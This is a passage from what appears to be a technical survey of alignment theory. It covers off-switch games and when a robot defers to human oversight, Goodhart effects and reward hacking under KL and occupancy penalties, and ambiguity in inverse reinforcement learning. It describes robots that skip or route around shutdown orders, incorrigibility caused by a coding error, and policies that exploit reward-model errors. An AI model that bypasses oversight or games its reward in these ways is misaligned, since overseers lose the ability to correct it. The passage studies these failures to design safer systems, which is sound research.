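- defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks only harmful actions, as in the opening section's last example. The paper's first theorem is that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Deferring has this advantage only if the human's decision depends on the action's value. If lightning struck the switch 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would act at once.

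Researchers call models of this kind assistance games or, in older papers, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They are hard to solve exactly, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that gives effective help in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible player goals.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal Bayesian agent's expected utility. Whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken without the information. Its best action after each possible piece of evidence is therefore at least as good as that original action, so it does at least as well on average. In the example, deciding with the human's verdict is worth 6, compared with 2 without it. *The Off-Switch Game* presents its first theorem as an exact analogue of Good's result.

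Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's theorem requires the agent to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Learning must also leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. The off-switch theorem further assumes that the human's decision perfectly reveals whether the action is good.

### When the human makes mistakes

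Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.05.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Highest error rate the robot tolerates |
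|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. The last row also shows that a confident robot gains little by asking. If waiting for an answer wastes time worth 0.02, the robot will act without asking, even if the human never makes mistakes.

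Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Let g be the chance that the human blocks a good action and b the chance that the human allows a bad one. Deferring then beats acting when

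(1 − p) × (1 − b) × L > p × g × G.

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the good the human blocks. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that its action is good, and G and L are both 10. It will defer to a human who allows half of all bad actions but never blocks a good one, because the harm prevented (0.25) is more than the good blocked (0). It won't defer to a human who catches every bad action but also blocks 6% of the good ones, because the harm prevented (0.5) is less than the good blocked (0.57). A confident robot is therefore more willing to defer to a human who misses bad actions than to one who blocks good ones.

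The case for deference also depends on whether mistakes happen when the stakes are high. In one of Neth's examples, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected value of 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, the robot books without asking.

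Neth's calculation assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. *The Off-Switch Game* instead uses a version of the softmax rule, which assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. With this rule, the robot in Neth's hotel example defers unless Alice is wrong more than about 8% of the time. So small changes to the model of human error can change the threshold several-fold.

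Designers could try to make the robot defer more by making it less certain. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Listening without obeying

Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the robot is 95% confident that its action is good. If the human objects, the robot's confidence falls to about 68%, so it still expects to do better by going ahead. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because hearing an objection does no harm to a robot that can ignore it. But an off switch is useful only if the robot can't ignore it. Neth uses this difference to show that the analogy with Good's theorem is imperfect, because deferring removes one of the robot's options, while learning leaves them all open.

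Designers might respond by building a robot that assigns zero probability to human error. Neth answers that such a robot would do badly at tasks that require understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

The other conditions of Good's theorem may also fail. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do either in general. An agent that understands this can't be certain that it will update correctly. Neth argues that an expected-utility maximizer with any such doubt should refuse free information in some situations.

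This doesn't show how often such situations arise. In the worked example, a robot that expects to misinterpret some of the human's answers behaves as if the human made more mistakes. A 95% confident robot would defer to a human who errs 3% of the time, or to a perfect human whose answers it misinterprets 3% of the time. With both kinds of error, the chance of a wrong result is 5.8%, above the 5% limit, so the robot acts without deferring.

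Neth also considers agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, because they may avoid information that could mislead them. The extra weight makes little difference in the worked example. Suppose an agent values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. At 95% confidence, it tolerates an error rate of about 5.2% instead of 5%, so it is slightly more willing to defer.

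Neth accepts that a robot might still defer most of the time, but he objects to the promise of "provably beneficial" AI because a single failure to defer could be irreversible. He argues that strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions apply more widely but prove little. The calculations above suggest a middle course: prove how much error deference can tolerate, then measure the error.

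### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept the human perfectly rational. In their example, a robot has obtained some code to delete files on a human's computer. The human knows which operating system the computer runs, and the robot knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

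| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The robot can do better if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The optimal robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

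Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the robot always asks before running code. When the human knows the full number, the robot runs one type of code without asking. The full number lets the pair avoid the worst outcome and no other, but only if the robot stops asking about that type of code.

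Full communication solves the problem. If the robot can tell the human which system the code is for, the human approves exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the robot's observations add no information about the situation beyond what the human's observations provide, even if the human doesn't know everything. But partial communication can backfire. They construct games in which allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

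If the payoffs in these games are right, a robot that bypasses the human is doing what is best for the human. But Garber and colleagues point out that payoffs may not capture everything people care about, and a robot that maximizes the wrong payoffs may bypass the person who could have stopped it.

### A wrong model of what people want

For example, two robots might each be 95% sure that their actions are good, while the human overseeing them errs 10% of the time. Neither robot defers. The first is right about its reliability, so it averages 9 by acting at once and would have averaged 8.5 by deferring. The second is overconfident, and only 60% of its actions are good. It averages 2 by acting at once and would have averaged 5 by deferring. The theorem applies to both robots in the same way because it is stated in terms of their beliefs.

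*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple programming error can also stop a robot from deferring to humans. A robot can take a safe path worth 1, or a risky path worth 2 or −50 depending on a fact that only the human knows. The robot thinks both values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still unsure about the fact and still learns from the human's orders, but it takes the risky path whatever the human orders, because it believes that path is worth at least 2.

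The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The human can never earn more than 2, so using the robot does more harm than good on average. Adding a shutdown option halfway along the risky path changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no reason to take it.

Wrong assumptions about what people might care about can also be dangerous. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that uses a person's orders to infer how much they value each feature of an action. If the robot's model leaves out features that matter to people, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than a robot that obeys every order. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient at first and still ends up outperforming blind obedience.

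Milli and colleagues also found that the ideal Bayesian robot isn't always the most robust, because it can choose badly if it misjudges how often people make mistakes. A simpler robot ignores its prior beliefs and assumes the person has the preferences that make their orders most probable. In their model, misjudging the error rate multiplies all of the simpler robot's estimates by the same factor, so its choices stay the same.

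A robot may also stop deferring once it has learned all it can, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. This may be harmless if it has learned people's preferences perfectly. But a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI so convinced that you love vanilla ice cream that it dismisses your pleas for chocolate as a bias. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it no reason to ask whether people want paperclips.

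### Realizability

The paperclip AI does not satisfy realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Many Bayesian safety guarantees need this assumption. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. A guardrail that keeps enough theories will then keep the true one, so the highest risk estimate among them is at least the true risk.

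The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.00005 if the true theory's prior is one in a thousand, and below 0.00000005 if it is one in a million. If the prior is zero, no positive α meets this requirement.

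Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail, which is more cautious at lower values of α, on an agent that chose among ten actions and "exploded" if its reward exceeded a threshold. The true theory was always one of 1,024 possibilities with equal priors, so realizability held by design. A 95% guarantee required an α below about 0.00005, but the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero. The agent often exploded when α was close to one. With a large α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

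If the true theory is not among those the agent considers and the data are independent samples, the agent's beliefs settle on whichever theories come closest to predicting the data. These may still be wrong about harm. For example, the agent could favor a theory that predicts everyday events well but treats a rare poison as harmless over a cruder theory that gets the poison right. Bengio and colleagues suggest that theories covering only part of the world might avoid the need for one completely correct theory, but leave this as an open problem.

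*Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies what happens when an agent with a wrong model keeps learning from the results of its own actions. It compares an honest action with a sycophantic one. An agent with a correct model settles on whichever earns it more reward, but an agent with a wrong model can settle on either, because each action can produce data that seem to confirm the beliefs that led to it. Deference could fail in a similar way. A robot that wrongly thinks people give bad advice will stop asking for it, and so will never see the advice that would have corrected its mistake.

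### What designers can rely on

The claim that uncertainty makes a robot always defer is fragile. A weaker claim survives most of these changes: a robot that shares the human's payoff and maximizes expected utility will defer if it *believes* that the harm the human will prevent outweighs the good they will block. This holds for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It also holds with private information, although the robot must then make the comparison separately for each thing it might observe.

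Designers can make this condition easier to meet by helping robots share what they know and by helping overseers avoid blocking good actions. Neither measure is enough if the robot has a wrong model of what people want. Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot too many possible features rather than too few, and having it obey every order for an initial period while it checks whether its model can make sense of the orders. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. This check can detect a missing feature, but Carey notes that a robot protected against only some kinds of error remains incorrigible when others occur.

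Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified piece of code than on a whole system of beliefs. In his example, hard-coding the faulty robot to obey a shutdown order raises the human's average payoff to at least 0.9, because the human can order the safe path and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. But if the robot finds a route around the place where the order works, it takes that route, and the average payoff becomes negative again.

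## Do Goodhart theorems hold for limited policies and regularized training?

Carey's faulty robot did harm because it maximized the wrong reward. Most designers face a milder form of this problem because they can't write down everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. People usually state Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For a proxy reward, this is the claim that training on the proxy improves the true reward at first and eventually lowers it. Exam results, for example, reflect what students know until the pressure to do well leads some of them to cheat.

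Goodhart theorems often assume that the agent can adopt any policy, or that optimization continues without limit. Actual training can reach only some policies, and developers usually keep the trained policy close to a starting point.

### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected rewards under the two functions, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

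J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A tie under either reward function doesn't make a proxy hackable. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic alone more than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot has eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms, and this proxy never rewards cleaning a smaller set more than a larger one.

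That changes if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The proxy ranks unreliable attic cleaning above reliable kitchen cleaning, and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two nonconstant rewards increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

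The theorem therefore requires only that the agent's policy can vary slightly. It still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem is missing a condition. With only two policies, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks them the same way, hackable if it reverses the ranking, and constant if it ranks them equally. The theorem needs at least three policies, and the frequencies with which they take each action must not all lie on one line. The omission is minor, like the unstated conditions that Coretto found in textbook statistics.

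A neural network on a digital computer has finitely many possible settings, so the finite result technically applies to it. But the result guarantees only that some harmless proxy exists, which may not be the designer's proxy. In the cleaning example, adding the policy "clean the attic 90% of the time" to the original eight makes the proxy hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a new proof of the theorem about stochastic policies, using the rates at which rewards change as the policy changes. The proof covers agents that have the right reward but mispredict the effects of their actions. Any such error that affects how the agent ranks policies will reverse the order of some pair, unless the faulty model makes all policies look equally good. For errors of this kind, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a harmless alternative.

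However, the reversals may be tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 0.001. If the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, it can earn at most 10, and the true and predicted outcomes can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than 0.09. If it plans about 100 steps ahead, it can earn at most 100, and the limit on the gaps rises to 9. The limit is then about ten times larger as a share of the maximum reward, so the length of the plan matters as much as the accuracy of the model.

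### How often does training go wrong?

A hackable proxy need not lead to harm. A robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy will reliably clean both rooms, although it may ignore the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, partly because it counts policies that training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proved that omitting something people value can do far more harm under other assumptions.

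In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined the policies that optimization produces. They generated small Markov decision processes, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. They used one function in each pair as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nearly all the proxies must have been hackable, so hackability is a poor predictor of this kind of failure. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it does not estimate how often proxies that people design would fail this way.

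The explanation is geometric. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. Moving along the face can lower the true reward even if the earlier movement raised it.

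This suggests a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward while φ + θ is below 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, that is half the maximum.

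The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward function within the angle could start to fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. It also depends on a correct bound, and in the worst case a wrong bound is no better than not stopping. For example, if the designer assumes 30° but the real angle is 40°, a step at 55° to the proxy passes the test, although it may be 95° from the true reward and so lower it.

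### What a divergence penalty can limit

Developers of language models commonly restrain optimization with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q, this is

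KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if the distributions are identical. Developers hope that a model with a small divergence will produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the answer depends on how rare extreme errors are. The paper writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

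Suppose the probability of an error of at least t is 1/t². An error of at least 1,000,000 then has a probability of one in a trillion. If a new policy moves a probability of 0.001 onto such outcomes, the average error rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

When the error is Gaussian, the best way to use a given divergence is to shift the whole distribution. A shift of s standard deviations requires s²/2 nats, so 0.02 nats allows a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations.

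| | Error with tail 1/t² | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average error for 0.02 nats | At least about 1,000 | At most 0.2 standard deviations |
| Divergence needed for a rise of 1,000 | As little as one likes | 500,000 nats, if the standard deviation is 1 |

The heavy-tailed case requires so little divergence because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the factor by which an outcome's probability increases. Moving one-millionth of the probability onto errors of at least a billion also raises the average error by 1,000 or more, but adds less than 0.00003 nats of divergence.

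If the true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The proxy can then be arbitrarily high while the true utility is no better than at the start. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the theorem predicts wasted optimization rather than a loss of true utility.

The theorem also only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and the true utility might rise too. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or hold it near a target by adjusting the penalty. Once the reward is very high, a policy under such a cap can gain more by making its errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

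Tails matter even without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average utility to its starting level. If the error is independent and light-tailed enough, the average utility rises without limit. This second result, unlike the theorem about heavy tails and divergence, requires independence.

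### When the error depends on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a similar form of selection. They keep only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores and ask what happens to the goal as they become more selective. When the error is independent of the goal, they find:

| Goal | Error | Average goal under stricter selection |
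|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it began |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish three outcomes. The effect is benign if the goal reaches its maximum even though its correlation with the proxy vanishes among the top scores. It is weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The earlier paper used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scores, so the uniform goal with a power-law error is strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one.

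Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop independence. If the goal and the error are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among outcomes whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, which makes a + c positive whatever the covariance, so the goal keeps rising. Without this assumption, the goal can fall. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal drops by 0.25 for each unit added to the threshold. But a + c is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy before any selection, so a designer could detect such a bad proxy from ordinary data.

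Other light-tailed errors are harder to detect. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true utility V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of utility, and ordinary data would show a positive correlation between proxy and utility. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from outcomes with V below 1, since only those have errors. Stricter selection therefore can't raise the average utility beyond 1, whereas with an independent error it would rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the highest scores concentrate at the top of the range.)

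Dependence between the goal and the error can also make the effects of heavy tails worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal can't be negative, and very large errors occur almost only when it is close to zero. Selecting for a high proxy then drives the goal to zero, not just back to its average. The goal falls faster when the error has a *thinner* tail, because an extreme error then requires a goal even closer to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit, although the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal. The error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes, so they dominate the highest proxy scores.

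### Do measured errors have these tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and the best one they found scored about 1.9 points above average. The chat model was very unlikely to produce this string, so training it to do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

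This is evidence against very heavy tails, but it has gaps. The researchers measured the reward itself, not its error, and a sample of 30,000 reveals little about events with a probability of one in a billion. Suppose a reward model's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that one output in a billion scores 1,000 because of a glitch. The sample would have about a 0.003% chance of including such an output. A policy that produced these outputs 1% of the time would raise the average score by 10 while diverging by only 0.15 nats, whereas shifting the normal scores by 10 would require 50 nats. Because the scores are bounded, they are not heavy-tailed in the technical sense, but the penalty fails in the same way. Whether the penalty works depends on how much reward the policy can gain per nat, which is hard to measure by sampling.

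Experiments on overoptimization give more direct evidence. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as the "true" reward and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimized against a smaller model, the true reward rose and then fell. The decline was smaller when the imitating model was larger or had more training data. When they selected the best of many sampled answers, the true reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With independent Gaussian errors, the true reward would have risen roughly in proportion to d without declining.

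Light tails and independence together would have prevented this decline, so at least one assumption must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence failed, because a policy that exploits the reward model's errors may also acquire features that people dislike. They can't rule out that the reward models in the 2023 experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Measuring how utility varies with error among the outputs that optimization favours would help settle which assumption failed, but measuring the tails of the reward alone would not.

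### Penalizing where a policy ends up

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that a starting policy visits. They make no assumptions about tail shape or independence. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the starting policy.

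Their penalty uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The χ² divergence between two occupancy measures is the average squared relative change in these frequencies, weighted by how often the starting policy visits each. With gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

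If r is 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain. The bound also requires that the new policy do only things the starting policy has some chance of doing.

In the glitch example, making a one-in-a-billion output occur 1% of the time gives a χ² of about 100,000. The bound then subtracts about 190, far more than the proxy gain of 10, so a designer using this penalty would reject the policy. The glitch barely affects the correlation under the starting policy, so the designer can apply the bound without knowing about the glitch. But if the error has a tail of 1/t², its variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined. The bound therefore covers rare errors only if they are not too large for their rarity.

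Penalizing occupancy also handles small changes that accumulate. Suppose a starting policy has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting one is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 100 steps the chance of a mistake rises from about 10% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

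They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a policy without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better:

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
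| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Using either penalty instead of none makes a much larger difference than choosing between the two, except in tomato watering. The comparison favors both penalties because it uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real designer couldn't observe that reward. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was again a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

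A learned proxy can also look more accurate than it is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the training data. For any fixed average error, some data distributions still allow a bad policy, even with regularization. As with Nayebi's learned safety terms, the average error can be small despite a large error in a rare case, and optimization may then make that case common.

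### Which conclusions survive?

| Conclusion | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every proxy misranks some pair of policies | Robust | Room for small changes to a policy; two different proofs agree |
| A finite set of policies has a harmless proxy | Conditional | At least three sufficiently different policies, and a way to find that proxy |
| Optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward | Fragile | The proxy, the environment and the path of training |
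| A small KL divergence can hide a huge proxy gain | Conditional | Heavy-tailed errors, or rare errors that are large enough; independence is not needed |
| Light-tailed errors make optimization safe | Fragile | Independence between error and utility, which probably fails in practice |
| Early stopping prevents a decline | Conditional | A correct bound on the angle between proxy and true reward |
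| A χ² penalty on occupancy can prevent reward hacking | Conditional | A known correlation under the starting policy, and a proxy gain larger than the penalty |

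## Can assumptions about human irrationality make human rewards identifiable?

Designers who can't write down a good reward function can try to infer one from people's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose a driver takes a longer road that avoids a school. An IRL algorithm might infer that she cares more about the children's safety than about the extra minutes, but only if it assumes that she knew about the shorter road and planned her route sensibly. If she was lost, her route reveals little about what she wants.

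Inferring rewards from behavior is ambiguous even when the agent never makes mistakes. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same optimal policy. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. People also make mistakes, so the algorithm has to work out how they plan as well as what they want.

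### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The short proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

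Suppose Maria drinks coffee every morning, although she could have tea. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She likes coffee and chooses well |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She dislikes coffee and always chooses badly |
| Picks coffee regardless | 0 | 0 | She has a habit and doesn't care |

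Watching Maria for longer won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, and one can extend each of the three explanations to cover all of that behavior. An AI meant to help her might therefore make her coffee, throw the coffee away, or do neither. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an agent does when it doesn't know which reward function is right, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

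Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's policy. The three pairs above contain hardly anything else, so they are within a few instructions of the simplest possible pair. A realistic description of a person would also have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

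Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the realistic description is longer. They argue for this by citing the complexity of known biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour.

Their result about opposite rewards doesn't need the conjecture. Given any pair that fits, one can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, which takes only a few more instructions. The true reward function and its opposite are therefore about equally simple. But a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of only 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The prior might therefore strongly favour one of the two. Which one could depend on the choice of programming language, which is not evidence about Maria.

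### What an 88% choice reveals

Researchers usually address this problem by assuming a particular planner, most commonly Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax rule to people. The odds that a person picks A over B are e^(β × d), where d is how much more reward A gives than B, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at negative β the person tends to choose the worse option.

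Suppose a person picks A 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. So β × d is about 2. What this reveals about d depends on what the observer assumes about β:

| Assumption about β | Conclusion about d |
|---|---|
| None | It isn't zero |
| Positive | A is better |
| Between 0.5 and 4 | A is better by between 0.5 and 4 |
| Exactly 1 | A is better by 2 |

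The very weak assumption that the person is more likely to choose the better option excludes both the anti-rational planner and the fixed habit. More data would make the 88% more precise but would never separate β from d. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in a game, where multiplying the rewards and the noise level by the same number leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

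If β is the same for all of a person's choices, not knowing its size does little harm, because using the wrong positive β only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. This changes no preference between policies, even risky ones. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a Boltzmann model with the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly if the rest of the model is right.

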